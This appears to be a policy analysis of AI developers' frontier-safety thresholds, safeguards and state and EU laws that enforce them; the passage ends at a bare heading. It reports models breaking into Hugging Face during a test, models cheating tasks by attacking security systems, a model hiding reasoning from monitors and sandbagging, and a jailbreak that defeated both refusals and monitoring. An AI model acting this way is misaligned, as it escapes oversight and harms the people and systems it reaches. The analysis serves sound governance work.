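A developer that rates its own models decides what a threshold means and which test results count. If it reads the threshold narrowly or tests badly, a dangerous model can stay in the lower tier without triggering the stricter safeguards. Critics raised this worry about OpenAI in July 2026, after two of its models broke into Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test.

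### Did the July models reach Critical?

OpenAI has two conditions for the Critical tier in cybersecurity, and a model that meets either one belongs there:

1. The model can find and build "functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels" in many hardened, critical real-world systems without human help. A *zero-day* exploit attacks a flaw that the software's makers don't yet know about.
2. The model can devise and carry out a new attack strategy against hardened targets from start to finish, given only a general goal.

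One of the July models was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had just released, and the other was a more capable, unreleased model. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group that campaigns about OpenAI's nonprofit control, said the attack involved more than 17,000 separate actions over a weekend. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has...*, quoted several safety advocates who thought the threshold had been crossed. Tyler Johnson, founder of a watchdog called the Midas Project, said that "a plain reading" of the threshold suggested it had been.

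If OpenAI had said the models were Critical, its promise to halt development would have applied. The company didn't tell Nolan whether they were. It said it was reviewing the incident and would publish a technical report.

Johnson also saw how OpenAI could disagree. "All severity levels" might mean that a model has to produce exploits of every severity, including the worst, such as those that give an attacker deep control of an operating system. It was unclear whether the July exploits went that far. The first condition also requires "many" critical systems, and a break-in at one company that hosts AI models is weak evidence of that.

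The second condition doesn't mention severity, though, and it fits the July attack fairly well. The models worked for days without anyone directing the attack. OpenAI could still have argued that the strategy wasn't new or that the targets weren't hardened, but it would have had to do so publicly. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network asked for roughly this when he told Nolan that OpenAI should explain how the threshold works if the incident fell short of Critical.

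*On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, an early commentary on the framework's first version, warned that the framework "relies upon honoring its spirit and not gaming the metrics". It also said the Critical thresholds were too high. A high threshold makes a narrow reading more tempting, because a model can do something alarming and still fall short of some part of the definition.

### OpenAI applies the tier to Astra

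Less than two weeks after Nolan's article, OpenAI had to apply the same threshold to Astra, which had taken no part in the break-in. While the evidence was still inconclusive, the company paused internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet its stricter security rules, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI made a firm designation on 1 September.

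The evidence behind that decision includes Astra's 100% score on ExploitBench, a test of building exploits from known flaws. OpenAI worried that the model had seen some of the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 serious, recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. Astra again did far better than Sol, and it also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Experts also tested it against a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, and it built working attacks on both.

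OpenAI read the threshold broadly when a narrow reading would have saved it money and delay, which is good evidence against a general habit of avoiding the tier. It could have dismissed the perfect score as contaminated and stopped there, or argued that one browser and one operating system aren't "many" systems. Its own plain-language summary of what Astra can do also leaves out "all severity levels," which gave it another possible excuse.

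OpenAI calls Astra the first model it has designated Critical, so it must have rated the unreleased July model lower or not rated it at all. Astra's designation doesn't show which, and the August post rates Sol High but gives no separate rating for its more capable companion.

If the duty to halt begins when a developer decides that its model is Critical, the developer can also delay the halt by deciding slowly. On 28 August, four days before it announced Astra's designation, OpenAI restarted a large training run that it had paused. According to OpenAI, the new safety and security requirements were already in place, so restarting before the announcement may have made little difference this time.

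### Must a developer prove the danger or rule it out?

A threshold that only describes what a model can do leaves open who has to show whether the model has reached it. That matters whenever a test is inconclusive, because it is much easier to conclude that we cannot rule out a model having crossed the threshold than to conclude that it has.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model belongs in the higher tier if it can solve at least half of all tasks of some dangerous kind. The developer tests it on 20 of them. The second column gives the range of true success rates that fit each result, at 95% confidence.

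| Tasks solved | Range for the true rate | Tier if the developer must show a crossing | Tier if it must rule one out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 20 | 3% to 30% | Lower | Lower |
| 8 of 20 | 22% to 61% | Lower | Higher |
| 17 of 20 | 64% to 95% | Higher | Higher |

The rules give different results only in the middle row, but they reward opposite behaviour. If a developer has to move up a tier only once someone shows a crossing, its best way to stay in the lower tier is to test as little as possible, because a small test rarely shows one. If it has to rule out a crossing to stay in the lower tier, it needs a bigger test. With the score still at 40%, it would take about 100 tasks to bring the top of the range below 50%.

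Identity proofing puts the burden of proof on the applicant. If a service can't match her to her documents, it doesn't give her an IAL2 account, even though most people in that position are honest. Anthropic took a similar approach to its models in October 2024, when it began to require an affirmative case that a model was far enough from each threshold. Under the May 2025 version of its policy, it could deploy a model with its ordinary safeguards only if the model's abilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. Otherwise it had to put the stronger safeguards in place first.

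Anthropic's current policy handles doubt less consistently. It treats the AI research threshold as met "if we determine" that certain conditions hold, so an inconclusive test leaves the model below it. The sabotage threshold is met once it is "plausible" that a widely trusted model could do catastrophic damage, so the same degree of doubt puts the model above it. This second wording makes it much harder for a developer to stay below the threshold by testing too little.

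Requiring developers to rule out danger has a drawback. No test can prove that a model lacks an ability, and as models improve, more of them will land in the middle row. Some of those models will be harmless, and their users will face unnecessary refusals and delays. OpenAI reached a reasonable compromise with Astra by taking some precautions as soon as it couldn't rule out Critical and making a firm decision 25 days later. A written rule would need a deadline for that decision. Otherwise, a developer could keep a model in the middle row indefinitely, with whatever precautions the developer found convenient.

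### Anthropic rewrites its thresholds

Anthropic has published more of its reasoning about thresholds than most developers, which makes its changes easier to judge. Under the first version of its policy, from 2023, it would pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. One of the triggers was *autonomous replication and adaptation*, roughly a model's ability to copy itself and keep running without people.

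In October 2024 Anthropic turned that trigger into a "checkpoint". A model that reached it would get more tests, and Anthropic would speed up its work on stronger safeguards, but reaching it would no longer make those safeguards compulsory. Anthropic said it had set the original trigger while still working out what the threats were, and had since concluded that abilities at that level didn't need the stronger standard. The same update added a threshold for models that could significantly advance AI research, because Anthropic thought they might cause "rapid, unpredictable advances in AI".

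On 10 February 2026 Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the newer threshold, but admitted that confidently ruling it out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgements than the company would like. Crossing it would have obliged Anthropic to write up the main risks from a misaligned model and how it had reduced them. Anthropic published a report on the risk of sabotage anyway, as it had promised to do for models clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. That was a sensible response to doubt, because Anthropic did the work without having to settle whether the model had crossed the threshold.

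Two weeks later Anthropic replaced the whole policy. The new version described AI that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers pointed out that this could mean either double the progress in what AI systems can do or double the productivity of researchers, and in April Anthropic chose the first meaning.

In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, for a combined ninefold gain. Two years of that progress in one would be an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). AI tools that made every researcher twice as productive might fall far short of that, since doubling the work doesn't necessarily double the progress.

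In July Anthropic considered another case, in which AI only keeps progress from slowing. Suppose progress would have slowed from a ninefold gain a year to a threefold gain without AI's help, but AI keeps it at ninefold. The slower rate would take two years to produce the same gain (3 × 3 = 9), so AI has doubled the pace relative to what would have happened, but the field is moving no faster than before. Anthropic decided that this would not count, because the threshold was supposed to mark the beginning of runaway improvement, and here the trend might well continue at the same rate, with AI's contribution offsetting a slowdown from other causes. It conceded that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

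### Learning or moving the line

Both of the 2026 rewordings resolved an ambiguity in a way that means fewer models will meet the threshold, and both came within months of Anthropic's admission that it was getting hard to rule out that a model had reached the old one. Anthropic also has something to lose if a model crosses this threshold, because it has promised that if that happens and it has clear evidence that no rival is close, it will delay development until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.

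The timing of these changes has a plausible innocent explanation. People notice that a definition is vague when a real model comes close to meeting it, so honest corrections tend to come when they look suspicious. Readers prompted the April change, and the July change fits Anthropic's stated reason for adding the threshold in 2024, which was fear of rapid, unpredictable advances. The company also never claimed that its thresholds were fixed. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an Anthropic employee's personal account of the rewrite, points out that the policy always allowed revision, but acknowledges that people could easily have thought it was binding.

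A developer could do a lot to settle such doubts by rating its recent models under both the old and new wording and publishing both results. If no model changes tier, the rewording has probably done no harm yet. If one does, the developer should have to justify the change for that model with evidence it didn't have when it wrote the old wording. It also helps if the developer finalizes the new wording before it sees the next model's scores, and if its corrections sometimes make a threshold easier to reach.

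Anthropic's record is fairly good by these standards but incomplete. It has loosened thresholds but also added some, including one in March 2025 for models that could help moderately resourced state weapons programmes. Its changelog gives a reason for each rewording of the AI research threshold but doesn't compare models under the old and new texts. Anthropic described the April changes as "mostly clarificatory" while acknowledging that some were substantive. On balance, this looks more like learning than evasion, though readers have to take Anthropic's word that no model would have changed tier.

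### Tests that miss what a model can do

A well-worded threshold is little use if the test underestimates what the model can do. *Elicitation* means getting a model to show its full ability, through better instructions, better tools or more attempts. In 2024 Anthropic disclosed that some of its evaluations had lacked basic elicitation. It hadn't asked the model to reason step by step, or it hadn't let the model try several times and used the best answer.

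The number of attempts can greatly affect how capable a model appears. A model that solves a task one time in ten looks weak on a single attempt, but ten independent attempts give it a 65% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.9¹⁰). An attacker who can recognise a correct answer needs only one. Anthropic thought the risk that it had badly underestimated its models was low, and it deserves some credit for reporting the gap.

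Earlier versions of Anthropic's policy set numbers for elicitation, such as spending 1% of a model's computing power on it. They also required a buffer, so that a model wouldn't cross a threshold before its effective computing power had grown sixfold. Anthropic admitted that its tests in one area hadn't been designed to establish the buffer. In the 2024 revision it replaced both figures with general requirements, including one to match the effort it expects from attackers, because it thought the science of testing was too immature to support precise numbers. It was probably right, but an auditor can check whether a company spent 1% much more easily than whether it matched the effort expected from attackers.

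The stricter burden of proof also fails when elicitation is weak. Suppose a model can solve 55% of the dangerous tasks, but poor instructions hold it to 40%. After a 100-task test, the developer would be confident, but wrong, that the model is below the 50% threshold, and adding more tasks would only increase that confidence.

A model might also deliberately perform below its ability. OpenAI found that Astra had more control over its written reasoning than Sol did and was less likely to put incriminating information in it, which matters because OpenAI's monitors read that reasoning. These results came largely from tests in which OpenAI told Astra to evade monitoring, and in OpenAI's other tests Astra broke safety restrictions less often than Sol. The results still make low scores less reassuring. A high score is much better evidence than a low one, because a model can't fake a working exploit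 but can choose not to produce one. A developer that wants to show a model is below a threshold therefore needs some reason to believe the model was trying.

Testing can itself be dangerous. Staff use a model's tier to decide how carefully to handle it, but they have to test the model to find out its tier. Not For Private Gain lists how to test an unreleased model of unknown capability, and whether to supervise it, among the decisions OpenAI's staff made before the July break-in. At least until the tests are over, a developer should handle the model as if it were in the highest tier it can't rule out.

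### Perplexity as a trigger

Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, suggested a measure that leaves less room for argument about words. Jakub Pachocki is OpenAI's chief scientist, and *perplexity* measures how badly a model predicts text. The tester shows the model real text one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time and records the probability *q* that it gave to each token that actually came next:

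perplexity = exp(−average of log *q*)

A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a perplexity of 2 and a log-perplexity of about 0.69. Lower values are better. Developers usually call log-perplexity *pretraining loss* because they measure it after the first stage of training, in which the model learns from a huge body of text.

Pachocki expects new "transformative capabilities" once models reach a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70. He doesn't know what they will be, and he warns that developers may not be testing for them. This is the best argument for using perplexity as a measure, since a threshold about zero-day exploits doesn't cover a danger nobody thought to define. He proposes that developers agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and stay short of each one until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to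 go further.

But perplexity doesn't measure anything a model learns afterwards. In *reinforcement learning*, the next stage, developers reward a model for solving problems and completing tasks. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a measure of capability. An agreed limit could even stop a less capable model while allowing a more capable one. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored only 137, according to 凤凰网's Chinese news report *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (2026). Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that OpenAI's published figures show little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. A trigger based on perplexity alone would have detected almost none of the progress between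 them.

Even as a measure of prediction, perplexity can rank models in the wrong order. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows mathematically that the more accurate of two models doesn't always have the better perplexity. A model that is right more often can score worse if it is too confident when it is wrong.

That weakness makes the number easy to inflate deliberately. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the example of a very capable model that never writes the letter Z. It gives every token with a Z a probability of zero, so its perplexity is infinite and it would pass whatever the limit. More subtly, a developer could train a model that would score 0.69 to give almost no probability to a few harmless tokens that make up 1% of the test. If each of those adds 10 to the total instead of 0.69,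 the average rises to 0.99 × 0.69 + 0.01 × 10, or about 0.78. The model is then well outside Pachocki's window but just as useful to anyone who doesn't need those tokens.

Even honest developers would have trouble comparing their numbers. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...* (Davidmanheim, 2026) points out that Anthropic splits text into more tokens per word than OpenAI does. Each token is then easier to predict, so Anthropic's models would look closer to any fixed limit than they are. Testers can correct for this, but each company has a reason to prefer a correction that favours its own models.

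Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied for the company in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He praised OpenAI for publishing its figures and released Anthropic's own, but thought a limit on loss would need other measures alongside it. According to 凤凰网, he suggested tracking a model's ability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. He also worried that a limit on the first stage of training would push companies to do more reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce misaligned models.

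These objections are strong if perplexity is the only trigger, but Pachocki didn't propose that. Perplexity would work better if it could move a model up a tier but never justify keeping it in a lower one. A model that crossed the limit would get the full set of tests, and one that didn't would still have to pass the ordinary tests. A developer would then gain much less by deliberately worsening a model's score.

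OpenAI has not yet gone into that much detail. *People must remain in control of the future*, by Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, called for shared limits on 30 November. The first cutoff is still undecided, as *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) noted, and so is the evidence a developer would need to go past it. Larsen and colleagues still support the idea, partly because a concrete number is harder to game than a promise to write a good safety case. They want competent auditors to read the training code and data for signs of a spoiled score, and a reasonable third party to rule on disputes, though Pachocki's proposal doesn't name one.

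## Can a developer meet a tier with weak safeguards?

A developer that puts a model in a higher tier still has to decide which safeguards the tier requires and whether its own are good enough. In February 2026, OpenAI released a coding model called GPT-5.3-Codex and treated it as High in cybersecurity. Within days, the Midas Project accused the company of leaving out a whole class of safeguards that a High rating required.

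### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

In its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model, OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive evidence of High capability. But the model had passed the thresholds on all three of OpenAI's cyber tests, so the company couldn't rule out High capability and applied the tier as a precaution.

Under OpenAI's framework, a High rating in cybersecurity calls for safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that a watchdog had accused OpenAI of not putting them in place. OpenAI replied that it needed them only when High cyber ability occurs "in conjunction with" *long-range autonomy*, a model's ability to work on its own for long periods. It believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked that ability, and it called the framework's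 wording ambiguous. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, read the same documents and wrote that "it doesn't look ambiguous to me". The dispute mattered legally because California had just begun to require large AI companies to follow their published frameworks.

The rule is in a table in OpenAI's framework, with one column for the risk a capability creates and another for the safeguards. The phrase "in conjunction with" appears only in the risk column, where OpenAI describes how a model with both abilities might get round its monitoring and make every other risk harder to track. In the safeguards column, OpenAI requires protection against misalignment for large-scale internal deployment.

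OpenAI's reading has some basis. Safeguards address risks, and the only risk in that row that clearly involves a misaligned model requires autonomy, so a reader could infer that misalignment safeguards are needed only when the model has that autonomy. At least one outsider had doubts long before the dispute. In April 2025, the forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* listed misalignment safeguards among what a High cyber rating triggers, but added "probably".

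Still, the Midas Project has the better reading. The safeguards column already contains conditions, such as "for external deployment", so OpenAI could easily have added one about autonomy. Elsewhere in the framework, OpenAI says it might respond to long-range autonomy by requiring a report on misalignment safeguards for a model rated High in any area. If the cyber rule also applied only to autonomous models, it would add little to that.

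### Meeting the requirement without a safeguard

OpenAI could have tried to comply even under the stricter reading. Its framework accepts any one or more of five claims as protection against a misaligned model, provided they cover every plausible route to severe harm:

- The model can't carry out tasks on its own.
- It avoids causing harm even when nobody has given it instructions.
- It reliably follows instructions that rule out harm.
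- People and automated monitors will catch harmful actions and stop them.
- It lacks the access or permissions it would need.

The first claim is about what the model can do, and OpenAI lists no safeguards for it. A developer could therefore meet this part of the High tier with test results alone. That is reasonable if the results are right, because a model that can't act on its own can't do much harm without human help.

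Under the Midas Project's reading, OpenAI had to show that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked autonomy or provide some other protection, whereas under OpenAI's reading, it needed no safeguards until the model showed autonomy. OpenAI admitted that it had no robust test for long-range autonomy and was relying on substitutes. A spokesperson told Nolan that those substitutes and the judgement of internal experts had shown no such ability.

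The evidence in the system card was mixed. GPT-5.3-Codex completed 80% of OpenAI's simulated attacks on computer networks, compared with 53% for its predecessor, and OpenAI thought the results suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". US government testers saw the model still making progress on hard cyber tasks after tens of hours. But Irregular, a security company, found that the model solved none of the challenges in a test of long, multi-stage attacks.

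Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that GPT-5.3-Codex was better than human specialists at sabotaging AI research when told to do so. The tasks were short, so the results are little evidence of how well the model can work on its own for days. But Apollo warned that such gains may weaken safety arguments based mainly on what a model can't do, and OpenAI was making that kind of argument.

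OpenAI treated the model as High because it couldn't rule that out, but it treated the model as lacking autonomy even though it had no good test to rule that out either. The second decision meant that OpenAI didn't have to provide a safeguard it lacked. It did monitor its staff's use of the model, but only after the fact, and it conceded that this wouldn't be adequate for a formal report on internal safeguards.

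OpenAI kept a stricter-looking rule in its framework, published its narrower, weaker reading in the system card, and promised to make that reading explicit in a future version of the framework. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have clarified the framework before the release. That seems right, because OpenAI's leaders could have changed the text first and defended the change.

### The safeguards that July's test lacked

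The break-in at Hugging Face reopened the dispute. The models had worked alone for days, and OpenAI had rated one of them, GPT-5.6 Sol, High in cybersecurity. Both conditions seemed to hold even under OpenAI's reading. The founder of the Midas Project asked Nolan, "where are the safeguards now".

OpenAI could still answer that a cybersecurity test isn't "large-scale internal deployment", a phrase its framework doesn't define. In August, OpenAI said its monitoring had focused on internal use and large training runs, which it considered the riskiest work, and hadn't covered every run in which a model could use tools. The company later tested the safeguards its public products had in July and concluded that they would have prevented the break-in. If that is right, OpenAI had adequate safeguards but wasn't using them where it needed them. A rule that applies only to "deployment" can leave tests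 without safeguards, even though a model can do the same damage during a test.

### Anthropic removes some insiders from ASL-3

Anthropic has also narrowed a safeguard, but it did so in the policy itself. Until 2026 it grouped its safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-3 was for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The security half of ASL-3 required the company to be highly protected against most attackers who might try to steal a model's weights.

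Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy took effect on 14 May 2025. It included "internal employees" among the attackers ASL-3 had to stop, but a footnote excluded "sophisticated" insiders and those working for a state. On 22 May, Anthropic activated ASL-3 for the first time, for Claude Opus 4.

The word "sophisticated" is misleading here, because Anthropic defined it by access, not skill. It applied to anyone who had lasting access to the systems that process model weights or could request temporary access. ASL-3 still covered employees with no way into those systems, but it left out the people best placed to steal a model, even those with ordinary skills.

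Anthropic based its exclusions on its threat model, its account of who might do harm and how. For example, it left out states that specifically target the company, because further testing should confirm that the model wouldn't make them much more dangerous. This reasoning works for an insider who steals for a state with its own weapons experts, but much less well for an engineer who steals the weights for money. He could sell them to a terrorist group, the kind of attacker that ASL-3 was supposed to keep away from the model.

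RAND's third security level, by comparison, covers insiders as well as criminal syndicates. Protecting weights from the people who work with them is hard and slows their work, so Anthropic may have had good reason to leave it for a higher level. It promised to keep strengthening its protections against insiders as it prepared for that level.

The timing is still awkward. Anthropic's policy already had a procedure for a developer that couldn't meet ASL-3 in time. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer could approve interim measures that gave the same assurance by faster or simpler means. If no interim measures were good enough, Anthropic had to restrict the model. The rules were sensible and much like NIST's rules for compensating controls, but Anthropic didn't need them for risks it had moved outside the standard.

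### Astra arrives before its standard

OpenAI hadn't specified any safeguards for the Critical tier when Astra seemed close to it in August 2026. The forum post on the framework had pointed out this gap sixteen months earlier.

OpenAI added safeguards while it was still deciding on the tier. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) and the company's earlier posts describe five main kinds:

| Safeguard | What OpenAI did for Astra | What it depends on |
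|---|---|---|
| Isolation | Tighter limits on what the model can reach, and encryption of its saved copies | Software that the model can't break out of |
| Alignment | Training to respect limits, and tests it must pass before wider internal use | The model behaving the same way outside tests |
| Monitoring | Automated checks of its reasoning and actions whenever it uses tools | Signs of trouble that the monitor can recognise |
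| Refusals | Training to refuse harmful cyber requests, with a stricter limit for risky accounts | The model recognising a harmful request |
| Restricted access | Advanced cyber work for a small group of testers first | OpenAI knowing whom it can trust |

This is far more than OpenAI had for GPT-5.3-Codex, and some of the test results are encouraging. In one experiment, OpenAI gave models very hard tasks that they could cheat on by attacking the surrounding security systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, tested without the public product's safeguards, tried to do so in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. But OpenAI later added a warning to the system card that a lack of failures in its tests doesn't establish that the model is reliable elsewhere, partly because models can notice when they are being tested.

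It is harder to say whether these safeguards meet a Critical standard. On 1 September, OpenAI wrote that they must "robustly prevent" malicious users from carrying out the attacks that define the tier, and "rapidly detect and contain" harmful actions by the model. These are good aims, but OpenAI didn't publish a pass mark, so nobody outside the company can tell whether Astra would have failed if it had refused 85% of cyber jailbreaks instead of 91.5%. OpenAI also wrote the standard after seeing what Astra could do and which safeguards the company could build, so the safeguards were unlikely to fail it.

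The response times are easier to assess. In August, OpenAI aimed to alert staff within 30 minutes after its monitoring system flagged something worrying. For the most serious alerts, staff were then expected to pause the work unless they could establish within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. A harmful run could therefore continue for about an hour, enough for roughly 350 actions at the average pace of the July attack.

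OpenAI has since tightened this. In November it announced that it trains models in environments with no internet connection, and that training stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has got online, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026). For research work, it can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. An outside auditor could time that, which makes it a better requirement than "rapidly", but it doesn't cover the time before somebody gives the order.

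### Do the layers fail together?

OpenAI defends its safeguards partly by pointing to the number of layers. The layers add much less protection if one attack can defeat several of them, as it can with a password and a texted code.

GPT-5.3-Codex had four safeguards against misuse: training to refuse, an automated monitor, penalties for accounts that broke the rules, and identity checks for some users. But the last two relied heavily on the monitor. OpenAI used the monitor's output to decide which accounts to investigate. Logged-in users had the advanced cyber functions by default and had to verify their identity only if they often used the riskiest ones. Someone whose requests got past the monitor might therefore never have to verify their identity.

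The monitor had two stages, and the second examined only what the first flagged. OpenAI set the first to catch at least 90% of material about cybersecurity. On a set of difficult examples, the second caught 88.8% of the model's risky or harmful responses. If those rates applied to the same material and the misses were unrelated, the two stages together would catch about 80% (0.90 × 0.888), less than either alone. Chaining stages this way saves computing power, but they shouldn't count as extra layers of protection.

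The UK AI Security Institute found a more direct sign of shared weakness when it tested GPT-5.3-Codex with the monitor on and blocking. After about ten hours, its testers had a general technique that obtained prohibited answers to roughly 78% of their test requests, given up to 200 tries at each. The technique apparently got past both the model's refusals and the monitor.

This weakens part of OpenAI's case for releasing the model. The company argued that people who got past the refusals would still face detection by its monitoring. A technique that also fools the monitor makes detection less likely. Detection is still possible, because someone who needs many attempts will probably trigger the monitor on some of them, and OpenAI counted each account's warnings over time. Readers most need to know how often the refusals and the monitor fail on the same request, but the system card only gives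 separate test results for each.

The worry with Astra is that it could defeat several safeguards itself. OpenAI found that Astra could sometimes evade its internal monitors on sabotage tasks when instructed to try, as well as underperform in tests without being caught. A model that hid its intentions could therefore pass its alignment tests and then escape the monitoring meant to catch what the tests miss. But the monitoring doesn't rely entirely on what the model writes, because it starts with detectors that inspect activity inside the model.

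Isolation should fail for different reasons than monitoring, since it doesn't depend on what the model is thinking. But a Critical cyber model is unusually good at breaking through barriers. OpenAI tested Astra on 22 pieces of software inspired by those in its own systems, and it broke through 10, compared with one for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI points out that its security also relies on further barriers around this software. It has also designed its network controls so that one compromised part doesn't by itself give access to the internet. That is the right way to deal with a shared weakness, and it is more convincing than adding another monitor of the same type.

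### Gaming, ambiguity or neither

None of these cases clearly shows compliance-floor gaming.

| Case | Did the company meet the wording? | What protection was missing? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | Only on OpenAI's reading | Adequate monitoring of internal use | Ambiguity, though the text favours the Midas Project |
| The July models | It depends on what counts as "large-scale internal deployment" | Monitoring that covered the test | Undecided |
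| ASL-3 | Apparently, after Anthropic narrowed it | Protection against insiders with access to weights | An open loosening; motive undecided |
| Astra | No earlier Critical standard existed | Reliable detection of a model that hides its intentions | No sign of gaming, and no independent standard to test against |

Internal records could settle the two disputes about wording. OpenAI's account of an honest drafting mistake would be convincing if its staff had written down the autonomy condition in 2025, before they had a High cyber model, but it would look much more like an excuse if the condition first appeared after GPT-5.3-Codex had passed the cyber tests. For Anthropic, it would help to see any assessment from early 2025 of whether the company could meet ASL-3 with those insiders included.

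## Do laws that enforce frameworks reward weak tiers?

Since January 2026, California has been able to fine a large AI developer up to $1 million if the developer breaks its own published framework. The threat of a fine gives developers a reason to keep their promises, but it may also give them a reason to promise less, because California doesn't set a minimum for what they must promise.

### What California and New York require

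California's SB 53 applies to companies that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, but its rules on frameworks cover only those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires these companies to write, publish and comply with a framework. The framework must describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including how it sets capability thresholds, which safeguards it applies when a model could be dangerous, and how it uses outside testers.

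The company chooses its own approach. Even having several tiers is optional, since the law lists them only as something the thresholds "may include". The law doesn't clearly forbid a company from publishing a single threshold that no model is likely to reach for years. If the company later makes a material change to the framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, but nobody has to accept the justification.

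California gives no official the power to inspect a developer or test its models. The state's Office of Emergency Services receives confidential summaries of the risks from models that companies use internally, usually every three months. It also receives reports of "critical safety incidents", but a loss of control counts as one only if it causes death or injury. The July break-in at Hugging Face apparently caused neither. OpenAI may therefore have had to report it only if its models had deceived the company to get around its controls, in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk. The law also protects whistleblowers, who may be the attorney general's best source on what a company does privately.

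SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about compliance with a framework, except for statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable at the time. The exemption doesn't cover the duty to follow the framework, so a company that honestly misreads its own rules can still be liable. In a dispute like the one over GPT-5.3-Codex, a developer might be cleared of making a false statement but still be penalized for breaking its framework. The good-faith exemption was added late, according to the California Legislature's analysis of the bill, and another late amendment cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

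New York went further at first. The RAISE Act that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 prohibited companies from deploying models that posed a risk of critical harm, according to AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025). This was the closest either state came to a minimum standard. But DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reported that Hochul objected to the bill because it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". In March 2026 she signed a replacement, modelled on California's law, that takes effect on 1 January 2027.

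The replacement, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, lets the developer set the tiers and has no general ban on dangerous deployments. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* notes that it also cut the maximum penalties by nine-tenths, so a first violation can now cost a developer $1 million and each later one $3 million. The final law also omits the third-party audits in earlier drafts, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

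New York is still stricter than California in a few ways. Companies' frameworks must describe their methods "in detail", and companies must report a serious incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. New York is also setting up an oversight office that can write rules, a broad power that DWT says California didn't give its own agency. Spangler (2026) reported in September, in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, that Hochul has said the state could require safeguards such as a "kill switch". If the office can do that by rule, New York could end up with a minimum after all, but the power to implement a transparency law probably doesn't extend that far.

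On 17 November, the attorney general announced a unit to enforce the law, and large developers must register by 1 January, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). The two state laws might not last, because President Trump has ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI rules that they consider too burdensome.

### The EU sets part of a minimum

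The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce the large-scale risks those models create. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives companies a way to show that they comply. Signing it is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign has to show compliance another way.

Under the code's safety and security chapter, developers still write their own tiers and decide how much risk is acceptable. But the tiers must be measurable, refer to what the model can do, and include at least one that the model hasn't reached. Developers must also cover four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. Their security goals must account for insiders, some of whom Anthropic left out of ASL-3.

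These rules would prevent some of the vaguest frameworks, although a developer could still set a measurable tier too high or attach poor safeguards to it. However, companies that sign must give the EU's AI Office their full frameworks and a report on each model. They must also use independent outside evaluators, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they cannot find a qualified evaluator.

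| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act as amended | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum for the tiers | None | None in the law itself | Measurable, with at least one not yet reached |
| Who writes the tiers | The developer | The developer | The developer, within the code's rules |
| Who can inspect | Nobody; the state receives summaries and incident reports | The state office receives summaries and incident reports, and can write rules | The European Commission can demand documents and evaluate models |
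| Breaking a framework | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | No separate penalty, but it can be evidence of breaking the AI Act |
| False statements | The same, with a good-faith exemption | The same, with a good-faith exemption | A fine for giving the Commission misleading information it has asked for |

The AI Act allows the Commission to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $10 billion in turnover, the maximum is $300 million, or 300 times California's maximum for one violation. The Act set August 2026 as the date when these fines could begin.

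### Why a modest promise is safer

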